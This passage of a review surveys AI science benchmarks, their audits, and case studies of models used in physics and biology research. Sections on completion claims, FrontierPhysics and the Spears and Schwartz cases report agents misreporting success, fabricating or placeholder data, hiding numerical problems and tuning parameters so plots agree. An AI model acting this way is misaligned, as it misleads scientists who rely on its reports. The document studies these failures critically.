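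CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest measure of how much faulty questions affect scores. A model's score rose by 26 points after the questions were corrected, even though the judge was the same and the model had tools both times. Of the 50 questions, 29 were repaired, one was removed and 20 were left unchanged.

On HLE-Physics, the auditors removed faulty questions instead of repairing them, and they looked for faults only among the questions GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Any faulty question it got right stayed in, which inflates its score, though probably not by much. In the run used for the audit, the model solved 108 of the 116 remaining questions at least once, counting four correct answers that the judge had rejected. If 20 of those 108 were also faulty, removing them would lower the share from 93% to 92%.

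Comparisons with other models are more doubtful because the auditors removed the faulty questions that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score but kept any that lowered only its competitors' scores. Question selection in FrontierScience creates a bias in the opposite direction. After the removals, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on HLE-Physics grew from 6 points to 14. Some of that growth may come from the auditors' selection. GPT-5.6 Sol also had tools, while Gemini did not.

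### The CritPt repairs

A small omission in one CritPt challenge leaves its answer ambiguous. The challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which magnetic spins sit on a honeycomb lattice and each interacts with its three neighbours in three different ways. The solver must count the lowest-energy states and give their energy to three decimal places. The question sets the strength of all three interactions to 1 but doesn't specify whether the 1 multiplies a product of two Pauli matrices, σσ, or a product of two spin operators, SS. Since S = σ/2, the second product is a quarter of the first, so an energy of −8 in the first convention is −2 in the second.

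The auditor repaired the question by writing out the energy formula in full:

H = −Σσˣσˣ − Σσʸσʸ − Σσᶻσᶻ,

where each sum runs over one of the three kinds of neighbouring pair. This leaves the physics as hard as before and gives the question one answer. Some specialists might call the repair unnecessary, because Alexei Kitaev used Pauli matrices when he introduced the model. The auditor considered both conventions common enough for the question to be ambiguous.

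Repairs like this account for little of the rise from 32.3% to 87.5%. Ansari and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 56 of the 70 challenges before changing a word, and it already scored 82.6%. Repairing 19 challenges and dropping two added about 5 points. The other 50 points came from changes in how they ran and marked the test:

- The original score covers all 70 challenges. The audit covers 56, because the group had no reviewers for the rest.
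- Artificial Analysis, which measured the original score, runs CritPt without an agent harness. The Yale-led group ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with tools.
- The official reference answers are secret, so the auditors worked out their own.
- A model judge compared the answers, whereas the official server uses a program.

The 14 missing challenges cannot explain most of the gap. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges means about 22.6 were solved. If all of those were among the other 56, the score on those 56 would be 40%, still 42 points below the new score. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 14 missing challenges, its score on the full set would be about 66%, twice the original score.

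Tools may explain much of the gap. They more than doubled GPT-5's score on CritPt, and a stronger model might gain more. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation and compare it to the marking failures on PHYBench, but nobody has measured how much each change contributed. Submitting the Codex answers to the official server could test the effect of tools.

The auditors' reference answers are the hardest part to assess. If they differ because the official answers are wrong, the original score was unfair. But each challenge had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools but was responsible for checking the result. A reviewer who made the same mistake as the model would have marked a wrong answer correct. Comparing the two sets of answers would settle this, but only CritPt's authors could do it.

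Ansari and colleagues cite a separate audit by Anthropic that supports the main finding. Anthropic's experts corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version, averaged over 16 attempts. The highest score on the original CritPt is only 35.7%, by the newer Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*.

The CritPt team has since released a revised dataset, CritPt v2. It is unclear whether the team was responding to either audit, but the revision suggests that it also saw a need for changes. Artificial Analysis gives models a code-execution tool on the new version and keeps its results on the old one separate. It also runs HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The teams behind the other four benchmarks do not appear to have replied publicly. Ansari and colleagues could check only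 the 100 PHYBench questions with public solutions, because they asked the PHYBench team for the other 400 solutions and did not get them.

### Mistakes on sound questions

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still had at most one accepted answer in four attempts on 45 of the 462 remaining questions. Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in these failures.

Sometimes the model answered a slightly different question. In one problem, the task was to add the symmetry factors of three diagrams used in particle physics. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals, which gave about 0.09 instead of 192. Physicists normally divide by these factors when they add up diagrams, which is probably why the model did so. In all four attempts at a problem about light from a sodium lamp, the model used the one wavelength that solvers were told to exclude.

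Other answers held for only some of the cases the question allowed. One question asks whether a certain system is a superconductor. It allows the hopping strength t, which governs how easily electrons move between sites, to be zero. At t = 0 the electrons can still pair but cannot move, so the system cannot superconduct. All four attempts overlooked this case and accepted the claim that the system is a superconductor. In a CritPt challenge, every attempt ignored the complex phases of some parameters, which could have changed the sign of the result.

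The model also used correct results where they did not apply. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, the centre of mass of its fragments keeps following the original path while they are all in flight. In all four attempts at one problem, the model applied this rule to where the fragments landed. But fragments can land at different times, so their landing places do not show where the centre of mass was at any one moment. In three attempts at another problem, the model took a minus sign from a published paper's calculation of a related but different quantity.

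Hu and colleagues saw the same behavior on SciCode. One problem specifies an unusual form of a standard numerical method, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced it with the textbook form when they weren't given the background notes. These failures have little to do with how advanced the physics is, and a scientist who asks for a variation on a well-known calculation could encounter any of them.

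### FrontierScience has no published audit

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of FrontierScience, and it is not among the six benchmarks in the Yale-led study. Outsiders could check the 160 public questions, which come with answers or rubrics, but not the private ones.

The scores put a rough limit on the number of faulty Olympiad problems. If models always fail faulty problems, Apodex-1.0-H's score of 87.4% means that at most 12 or 13 of the 100 public problems can be faulty. Even 10 would matter, because GPT-5.2's score would rise from 77% to about 86% if only the 90 sound problems were counted.

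The Research set could contain many more faults. The best reported score is 63.3%, so as many as 22 of the 60 tasks could be defective. Each task also has a whole rubric that could contain mistakes, and the rubric for the sample plasma task seems to have a wrong coefficient in one formula. An audit would need specialists in plasma physics, polymer chemistry, immunology and many other fields. Even with a large group of physicists, Ansari and colleagues could not cover 14 of CritPt's 70 challenges.

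## Agents on research workflows and whole projects

GPT-5.2 scored 25% on FrontierScience-Research by writing one answer to each task. Many research benchmarks from 2026 instead give an agent a computer with data and scientific software. The agent works for minutes or hours and submits files such as tables, code or a paper.

Research projects test planning, which single questions usually do not. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), for example, the prompt describes the scientific problem but prescribes no analysis, so the agent must decide how to inspect the data, what to calculate, which intermediate results to check, and when the work is finished. Testers also have more to grade. They can rerun the agent's code, compare its tables with known values, and check its command log to see whether it ran the simulation that its paper describes.

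### A physics project from brief to paper

FrontierPhysics, which You and colleagues released in November 2026, comes close to assigning a whole research project. Its 56 tasks come from 42 physicists, who adapted their own research on subjects from neutron stars to soldering circuit boards. Each original project had to involve at least two weeks of work, and contributors reported spending an average of about 270 days on theirs. Fewer than a third of the 182 tasks they submitted were accepted.

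The brief for each task resembles what a supervisor might tell a student at the start of a project. It sets a goal and may suggest questions to explore, but gives no method. Reviewers, mostly physicists who had a PhD or were working towards one, checked that the brief contained nothing a competent researcher should know or be able to work out. The agent has up to ten hours to read the literature, plan and do the research, and submit numerical results and a paper fit for a peer-reviewed journal.

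In one task, the agent must find the laser setting at which a chain of atoms becomes ordered. It can take measurements on a simulated apparatus that holds at most three atoms, but the change is sharp only in a very long chain. The agent must therefore use its measurements to build a model, simulate chains of up to about 30 atoms, and extrapolate.

The extrapolation uses a quantity σ that measures the order in the middle of the chain. At the critical setting, σ for a chain of L atoms is proportional to

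[sin(π/(L + 2))]^(1/8).

If the agent divides σ by this factor, the result at the critical setting is the same for every length, so the curves for two lengths should cross there. A simpler formula, L^(−1/8), ignores the effect of the chain's ends. Between 9 and 13 atoms, σ falls by 3.7% according to the first formula and by 4.5% according to the second, so an agent that uses the second will see the curves cross at the wrong setting.

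GPT-6 Astra failed this task in all three attempts. It took more measurements than would be feasible in a real laboratory, did not calibrate the apparatus, and accounted incorrectly for the effect of the chain's ends on the calculation. Reviewers also found faults in the task's marking, but these did not change the outcome.

### Right numbers in a failed paper

An attempt passes overall only if it passes the verifier, a program that checks its numbers, and clears the rubric's blockers. An AI judge applies the blockers by reading the paper, the code and the record of the agent's work. You et al. tested 22 models, giving each three attempts at every task. The table shows six of them.

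| Model | Passed the verifier | Passed overall | Share of verified attempts that passed overall | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 60% | $27 |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 39.3% | 23.2% | 59% | $27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% | 59% | $5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 37% | $33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 26% | $9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.7% | 0% | 0% | $4 |

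Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 77 of its 168 attempts but passed only 46; the other 31 failed because of blockers. In a task on secure quantum communication, for example, GPT-6 Astra calculated the right results, but its papers left out what they meant for security and why one step of the method was necessary. In another, on the ageing of glass, it passed every numerical test but omitted a comparison of two models that the brief required.

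Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 did about equally well on the verifier, but Fable 5.1 was more likely to pass the blockers. A benchmark that checked only numbers would have missed this difference. The difference may be partly due to grading errors, since experts audited only GPT-6 Astra's attempts and the judge's accuracy on Gemini's is unknown.

Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for its pass rate, which accounts for the choice of tasks, runs from 18% to 37%. Opus 5.5 was also less consistent. It solved 25 tasks at least once but only 8 in all three attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 at least once and 9 in all three. The ten-hour limit rarely mattered for either model, because 95% of their attempts took less than five and a half hours.

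### Weak rigour and circular checks

To find out why agents fail, You et al. asked the physicist behind each task to read three of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at it, including the record of its work. A second group of physicists then checked their reports. Of the 168 attempts, 143 had failed. The reviewers blamed a lack of rigour in 48% of the failures, poor physical intuition in 34%, weak use of the literature in 27% and failure to follow instructions in 26%. An attempt could have more than one fault.

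One common failure of rigour is circular self-verification, in which an agent checks a result by a method that relies on the same mistake. In the short-answer problem about the Lagrange point L3, an agent that leaves the light mass out of the rotation rate gets x = −R(1 + 3α/4) instead of the correct x = −R(1 + 5α/12). If it puts the wrong answer back into its own equation, the forces balance, because the answer came from that equation. Repeating the check for a hundred values of α would not reveal the error. A better check would be to simulate the two masses moving under gravity and measure how fast they circle each other, since the measured rate would differ from the assumed one.

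GPT-6 Astra did something similar in several tasks. In a quantum machine learning task, it used a different circuit model from the one required, and its checks reused its own assumptions. In one attempt at a chemistry task, it checked its results with the same model that had produced them.

The agent also overlooked unusual cases. One cosmology task is to search galaxy data for a characteristic distance left by sound waves in the early universe. In all three attempts, the agent wrote a program that gives a precise distance even when the data contain no signal of it. A test on data without the signal would have revealed the error.

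The failures of intuition were often failures to recognise what matters in practice. In the soldering task, the agent did not consider that excess solder raises the risk of short circuits, and its risk scores barely changed under conditions that an engineer would recognise as dangerous. In the literature category, agents missed papers that the task's author considered essential, or failed to use them to support an argument.

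You et al. conclude that the agents' lack of physics knowledge is a smaller problem than their lack of rigour and intuition. The categories depend on the reviewers' judgment, though, and the first reviewer of each attempt had usually done the original research. Such a reviewer might mistake a different but defensible choice for a lack of intuition.

The reviewers also identified the nine failed attempts that should have passed. In one, the agent's calculation was correct, but the task required such a large grid of points that the program hit a run-time error. Correcting all nine raises the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. You et al. repaired the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts. This gave a pass rate of 19.6%, which they now report for GPT-6 Astra at this effort level.

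Nine wrongful failures out of 143 is about 6%. In the Yale-led audit of older physics benchmarks, 95% of the reviewed failures were not the model's fault. FrontierPhysics is probably more reliable, but the comparison overstates its advantage because many of its reviewers were judging their own tasks, while the Yale group consisted of outsiders.

### Workflows with a set method or output

Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, uses shorter tasks and does not require the agent to write a paper. Its first release, in August 2026, has 70 tasks from scientists' own research, such as fitting a model, reconstructing an image or calibrating a sensor. Forty-four are in the life, physical or Earth sciences, and the rest are in mathematics and engineering. Programs written for each task test the files the agent produces.

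Scientists proposed 920 tasks. Reviewers approved 464 proposals, contributors built 386 of them, and 70 passed the final checks. One condition for inclusion was that the leading agents could not already solve the task easily, so the selection problem described earlier applies here too. The low scores are consistent with many of the tasks being faulty.

Nine models made three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%, Claude Fable 5 21.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna 3.3%. Newer models would probably do much better. On FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its attempts, nearly three times Opus 5's 9.5%.

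BixBench3, a benchmark from the company Edison Scientific, gives agents longer jobs in biology. Koch (2026) explains on the company's website that each of the 20 tasks requires an agent to redo the analysis in a published paper from its raw data. The agent receives the research aim and a general plan and has to turn them into working software. The data average 67 gigabytes per task.

In a typical analysis, the agent might first count how often each gene's RNA appears in the raw data, then find the genes that are more active in one group of samples, and finally identify the biological processes that involve those genes. A program compares the table from each stage with the published one. The 20 tasks have 138 such tables in total, and a model's score on a task is the share of that task's tables that it reproduced closely enough.

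GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 13 models, with 48%, followed by Kimi K3 with 47% and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 46% each. Attempts took an average of 6.8 hours and cost an average of $43, and the largest took 24 hours and cost $525. Models with nearly equal averages could perform very differently on the same task. For example, GLM 5.2 reproduced half the outputs in a study of gene regulation in fruit flies, while GPT-5.5 reproduced a quarter.

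Edison had another model read each attempt and label its faults. Two faults, stopping early and repeating the same failed action, were about twice as common in the worst quarter of attempts as in all attempts. Of the 65 best attempts, one stopped early and none kept repeating a failed action. Weak attempts were also more likely to contain made-up or placeholder data in place of real results, though Koch does not report how often.

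The benchmark has to specify the methods, because a different but valid analysis could give a different table. It therefore tests only whether an agent can carry out an analysis that someone else has planned. Mistakes in the published tables would also count against an agent that did the analysis correctly.

### How small errors add up

AstaBench is a collection of more than 2,400 research problems from Ai2, a non-profit research institute. In the hardest part, an agent starts with a research idea and has to produce working code and a written report. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that its best agent from August 2025 often completed 60–70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the tasks without a mistake.

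Simple arithmetic can explain most of this difference. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

With p = 0.65, the completion rate falls to 3% after about eight steps. The table also shows why scores on long tasks can stay low for some time and then rise quickly. On a 50-step task, raising the per-step success rate from 95% to 99% raises the completion rate from 8% to 61%. This effect may have contributed to the fast gains on FrontierPhysics, where OpenAI's Sol models went from 7.1% (GPT-5.6) to 14.3% (GPT-6) and then 19.6% (GPT-6.1).

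The formula assumes that errors are permanent and independent, but often they are neither. In BixBench3, models reproduced 30% of the outputs that come straight from the raw data. If each later stage also had a 30% chance of success, they would reproduce only about 3% of the outputs that need three stages, but they reproduced 24% of those that need three or more. An agent that processes the raw data properly will probably do well on the later stages too, and a small error in an early table may not change the final list of biological processes.

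By spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall AstaBench score, 58.0%, compared with 53.0% for Ai2's own earlier agent. Opus 4.7 did best on the end-to-end problems, where it beat Opus 4.6 by 10.2 points but cost 65% more to run. A Claude model graded those problems, so the grading might have been biased in Opus 4.7's favour. GPT-5.5 led in coding and data analysis but did worse on end-to-end work. The update gives no newer figure for how many of the hardest tasks an agent completed perfectly.

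*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, does report both kinds of score. It tested agents on 97 scientific workflows, mostly in chemistry, materials science and biology. It comes from Apodex, the company whose agents did well on FrontierScience. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells growing into a gap. It must measure the gap in each image, calculate how fast the cells moved, and compare two groups, then submit a program, two tables, two labelled plots and a report.

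GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each completed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%), the most of any system, although the best average score was 87.9 out of 100. Apodex's own model completed 12 as a team of agents and 10 as a single agent. Grok 4.6 completed 60% of the quantum chemistry tasks, but no system completed any of the six tasks in electrochemistry and environmental science, where the best average score was 94.9.

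The best average is high, yet none of the 13 systems completes a single task, which is some reason to doubt the marking. A submission needs 99.9 points to count as complete. Where a criterion requires judgment, GPT-5.6 Sol marks it three times and the benchmark averages the results, so a deduction of more than 0.3 points in a single round fails an otherwise perfect submission. If a task had ten such criteria and the judge wrongly deducted that much in 1% of its markings, 26% of perfect submissions would fail. The judge found faults in 85% of the failed electrochemistry submissions, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. This gap may also reflect differences between the tasks, and nobody has published an expert review of the judge's decisions.

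An attempt can succeed despite tool errors. Su and colleagues found at least one tool error, such as a command that did not work, in 94.2% of successful attempts that used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and in 80.7% of failed ones. An agent can see an error message and try again. Errors that produce no message, such as a wrong sign or a missing label on a plot, are probably the ones that make attempts fail.

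The record of an agent's steps can reveal some of these. In a separate analysis, AI judges read 1,164 such records and rated the agents on six abilities. Agents did worst on what Su and colleagues call scope, which includes checking where a method stops working. This weakness resembles the lack of rigour that physicists saw in FrontierPhysics. The ratings mostly agreed with the final scores, but Claude Opus 5 had the best rating even though it completed fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6.

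### Reports of success that are not true

A scientist who delegates a job to an agent will usually read its closing message first. Su and colleagues searched the closing messages from 970 attempts by ten models in Claude Code for words that signal completion. They found such words in 641 of the 849 failed attempts (75.5%). Only 13 failed attempts ended with a message that work was still in progress.

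Successful agents used the same language in 109 of 121 attempts (90.1%). Of the 750 attempts that ended with a claim of completion, those 109 (14.5%) were successful. The success rate for all 970 attempts was 12.5%, so the claim barely helps distinguish good work from bad. Its absence is slightly more informative, since only 12 of the 220 attempts without such a claim succeeded.

Most of these claims may have been honest. An agent that leaves a label off a plot may sincerely report that it has finished, and a search for certain words cannot distinguish an oversight from a lie. But agents that had missed far more than a label also made the claim, in 61.2% of the failed attempts that scored below 50 points.

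Some agents had evidence against their own claims. In a FrontierPhysics task on how polymers scatter radiation, GPT-6 Astra kept an incorrect rule for a sign and adjusted other numbers to compensate. Its papers presented the result as validated and described the unresolved problem only in an appendix.

Outright fabrication seems to be rarer among the best models. The FrontierPhysics reviewers recorded fabricated evidence or data in two of GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts. Placeholder data in BixBench3 suggest that fabrication may have been more common in weaker or older systems. How reliably it is caught depends on the judge. When Ai2 replaced an outdated judge in AstaBench, the new one penalised made-up results and placeholder code more reliably, so Ai2 had to regrade the earlier agents' work to keep the comparison fair.

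### Data and decisions from the laboratory

Computational tasks usually start from data already collected and organised. In a wet lab, where scientists work with biological samples, experiments fail, images are ambiguous and observations conflict. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026, with 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI is concerned that tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of such data, because researchers select those figures for publication. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short.

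*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well agents choose the next step in a research project, using 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees the records that existed when the scientists made the decision, but not their interpretation or what they chose. It must commit to a next step, and a marker checks its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's decision.

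GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, followed by Grok 4.7 with 29.6%. Opus 5.5 took about 35 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra about 5, so the extra time brought no visible benefit. The agents usually understood the earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. They did better with a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the necessary knowledge but did not see that it applied.

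The criteria treat the laboratory's choice as the correct one. But scientists often have several reasonable options and may choose between them based on cost, equipment or habit, so an agent that proposed a different but equally good experiment could lose many points. Reilly and colleagues also ran each agent only once per task, so neither the 40% scores nor the tie at the top is very precise.

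## What benchmark scores say about real research

A laboratory that chooses an AI model by its FrontierScience score is betting that a model good at such tasks will also help with research. The bet depends on four premises:

1. The tasks resemble the work that scientists do.
2. The marks reflect the quality of the answers.
3. The tasks are a fair sample of the field.
4. Skill at problems with known answers carries over to problems that nobody has solved.

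There are good reasons to doubt all four. Brueckner and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks that found frequent mismatches among the ability a benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and its scoring.

### From the test to the field

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of science consists of proposing new directions and hypotheses. FrontierScience hardly tests this, because every task states its problem. They consider this limit inherent to questions that a program can mark. The benchmark also leaves out images, video and laboratory work, and they did not measure how well humans do on it.

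Leaving out files makes the tasks less like real requests. In K-Bench, 125 of the 178 real requests from scientists included at least one file. The share of attempts that a majority of judges considered fully successful was 50.7% for requests without files and 35.6% for requests with them. The weak models scored 1.3 to 1.5 points lower out of 10 when there were files, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same. A text-only test may therefore make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are in practice.

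Benchmark scores can be misleadingly low or high. GPT-5.6 Sol's physics scores rose sharply after experts corrected the questions and the marking, so much of its physics had been correct despite the low scores. On SpatialBench-Long, only about a third of the runs in the top tenth by rubric score reached the right conclusion.

The FrontierScience tasks are not a random sample of research. The contributors wrote about their own specialities, and OpenAI filtered out drafts that its models solved easily. If a model can solve 50 of 100 draft tasks and the developers discard 33 of those 50, it will score 17 out of 67, or 25%, on the remaining tasks. Wang and colleagues do not report how many drafts they removed, so a scientist cannot infer from GPT-5.2's 25% what share of ordinary subtasks the model could do.

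### A baseline when few people can take the test

A human baseline would help show whether 25% is a low score. Because the tasks are so specialised, Wang and colleagues suggest finding experts in each speciality and deriving a consensus from their answers.

Three specialists per task would mean 180 attempts, or 540 to 900 hours of work at three to five hours each, which a large company could afford. Recruiting would be harder because the specialists must not have written or reviewed the task, and in a field as small as electron-conducting polyacetylenes, the best-qualified people may have written the paper that inspired it. Task writers could suggest colleagues, and the organisers could give each specialist only one or two tasks.

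The organisers should mix the human answers with model answers, remove the names and have the same judge mark them all. A human baseline would also test the marking, because if three specialists agree on an answer and it scores 6 points on the rubric, the rubric is probably at fault.

The fair comparison for one model answer is one specialist's answer, so a benchmark that reports a human consensus score should also report individual scores. If each specialist has an independent 80% chance of being right, the consensus of a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time.

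How agents compare with humans also depends on the time limit. According to Brueckner and colleagues, agents outscored human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, when both had two hours, but fell behind when both had eight because the humans made better use of the extra time. A baseline with a single time limit could have supported either conclusion, depending on the limit chosen. FrontierPhysics uses the original researchers' papers as its human comparison. These show what people achieved in months on their own projects, not what another physicist could do in the ten hours that an agent gets.

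### What scientists actually ask for

K-Bench avoids hand-picked tasks. In August 2026, Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, their company's service. They dropped 22 because at least one model refused the request or did not finish. Nine models received the first message and files from each remaining session, which gave 1,602 runs. Three AI judges opened the files each run produced and scored the run without being told which model had done the work.

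GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04 out of 10, where 8 means a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.80 to 8.23, so even the best model was only borderline acceptable on average. The three judges also decided whether the scientist would be satisfied without any follow-up. A majority said yes for 40.1% of runs, and all three said no for 45.9%. On 22 of the 178 requests, no model received a yes from a majority.

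It is unclear which model was best. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Claude Opus 5, but it was also one of the three judges. Opus 5 averaged 6.40 from GPT-5.6 Sol, but 8.15 and 8.29 from the other two judges, who both ranked it first. After adjusting for how strictly GPT-5.6 Sol graded in general, Brueckner and colleagues estimate that it favoured itself by 0.83 points, about twice its lead over Opus 5.

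The most common fault was overclaiming, which judges found in 31.4% of their assessments. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 33% for Opus 5 and 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A FrontierScience percentage does not include these rates, which a scientist choosing between models would want to know.

K-Bench has its own weaknesses. No scientist scored any of the runs, so a score of 8 from the judges may not match what a scientist would accept. No human expert attempted the requests either. Each model had one attempt and no chance to answer follow-up messages. The requests are private, so other groups cannot test new models on them. They also come from one company's customers, who presumably send work they think an AI can do, so K-Bench is a fair sample of what these customers delegate but not necessarily of research in general.

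### Case studies with GPT-5

The most direct way to test whether skill on benchmarks carries over to real research is to use a model on unfinished research. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes projects in which scientists did this. The four results it presents as new are all in mathematics. In physics and biology, GPT-5 mostly rederived known results, explained data or sped up calculations.

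One of the physics cases did produce a new formula. Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, studies the gravitational waves that cosmic strings would emit. These are hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. Earlier theory predicted that the power in the nth harmonic of a vibrating loop would fall as 1/n², but his simulations disagreed. After about six months, he had a formula for square loops and even n:

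Pₙ ∝ (ln n + ln π + γ)/n²,

where γ is about 0.577. The logarithm makes the power fall more slowly. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, the term in brackets grows from 6.3 to 10.9.

Scherrer asked GPT-5 Pro for the odd harmonics. The first attempt ran for hours until he stopped it. He tried again with a reference to his earlier paper, and after 40 minutes the model derived the same formula for large odd n by a different method. The result is new but modest, since loops of other shapes remain unsolved. The task also closely resembles a short-answer problem, because Scherrer had already written down the integral, expected the answer to take a certain form and could check it numerically.

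Alexandru Lupsasca's case shows how knowing the answer helps a researcher catch a model's mistake. He asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes static waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it wrongly replied that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, Lupsasca first asked it the same question for empty, flat space. It solved that and then found the right symmetries for the black hole in 18 minutes. He knew the first reply was wrong because he had recently found the symmetries himself, but a researcher with an open problem might have believed it.

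The immunologist Derya Unutmaz uploaded an unpublished figure from an old experiment to GPT-5 Pro. His laboratory had briefly treated human T cells with a drug that resembles glucose, and two weeks later more of them belonged to an inflammatory type called Th17. GPT-5 Pro suggested a mechanism his group had not thought of, in which the drug disrupts the attachment of sugars to proteins on the cell surface and so weakens IL-2, a signal that normally limits Th17 cells.

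The model proposed adding mannose, a sugar that should undo this effect without restoring the cells' energy supply. The laboratory had already done this experiment, and the result matched the prediction, but GPT-5 Pro may have seen the group's preprint describing it in training. The model also correctly predicted an unpublished result, that the drug would make engineered T cells better at killing cancer cells, though a guess at the direction alone has a fair chance of being right. The IL-2 explanation was still a hypothesis because the laboratory had not yet done the proposed experiments that would test it directly.

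Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used GPT-5 Pro to simulate how fusion spreads from hot fuel into cold fuel. The project took six hours. He estimates that it would otherwise have taken six person-months, and he calls this a saving of about a factor of 1,000. At 160 working hours a month, six person-months is 960 hours, so the factor is 160. He had to catch the model hiding numerical problems, replacing detailed calculations with approximations and reporting success when the results were noise.

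Spears seems to have missed some errors. The written model includes radiation losses and heating by particles that travel ahead of the burning region, and the theoretical explanation relies on both. But the printed program, which the case study describes as the complete code behind the main plot, deposits the heat where fusion produces it. Its radiation constant is also far too small. At 1 keV, a cubic metre of the dense fuel would lose about 10⁻²⁵ watts, while the standard formula gives about 10²⁷. The constant probably belongs to a version of the formula that uses the number of particles instead of their mass. Spears took the agreement between the theory and the simulation as evidence that the model had not misled him, but a simulation without these effects cannot confirm an explanation that depends on them.

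All of these cases come from people who chose to write about them. Bubeck and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, include some failures but do not report how many projects failed. Their collection therefore shows what GPT-5 could do with an expert's help, but not how often it succeeded.

### A formula for gluons

A more substantial result came in February 2026. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) studies gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A scattering amplitude is a number physicists use to calculate the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, which describes its spin relative to its motion. Physicists often assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has negative helicity.

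The usual argument that the amplitude is zero fails when the gluons line up in a certain way. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which the calculation must pair with another polarisation vector or with a momentum. A suitable reference direction makes every pairing of two polarisation vectors zero. Each polarisation vector must then be paired with a momentum, but at most n − 2 momenta are available, so the amplitude vanishes. Choosing this direction involves dividing by a quantity that becomes zero when the gluons are aligned, so in that case the amplitude can be nonzero. This alignment is impossible for real momenta in ordinary spacetime. It requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, which theorists use as a mathematical tool.

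The general formulas quickly get long, with 2 terms for four gluons, 8 for five and 32 for six. Apart from standard factors, the four-gluon amplitude is half the sum of two products of signs, so it can only be 1, 0 or −1. Guevara and colleagues wanted a short formula for any number of gluons in one special case, where a single negative gluon decays into positive ones.

GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured that formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. The physicists then checked the formula by hand with a standard recursion and confirmed that it met several other known conditions, such as the correct behaviour when one gluon's energy approaches zero. The paper does not credit AI with choosing the question or finding the gap in the old argument.

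OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) presents the finding as an interaction that many physicists expected not to occur. According to *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026), however, the result confirmed an earlier conjecture that these amplitudes are nonzero for a restricted set of momenta. The short formula still appears to be new, and other physicists can check it without trusting OpenAI because the paper includes the recursion.

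### Supervising Claude

In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard University, describes a whole project instead of one step. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a calculation about the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists describe the shape of this debris with a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and the project was to repair the prediction there.

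He chose a problem for a second-year graduate student, with established methods and an answer he was confident he could work out himself. When he asked the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, they all failed. He then divided the work into 102 tasks and limited himself to giving Claude written instructions, without editing its files or supplying his own calculations.

Claude had a 20-page draft after three days. It looked professional, but Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree. In one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty that it considered too large, then smoothed the curve. The paper's central formula was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to work this out. Claude then corrected the formula after he told it once to derive the faulty part from first principles. He also had GPT and Gemini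 check the calculations, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

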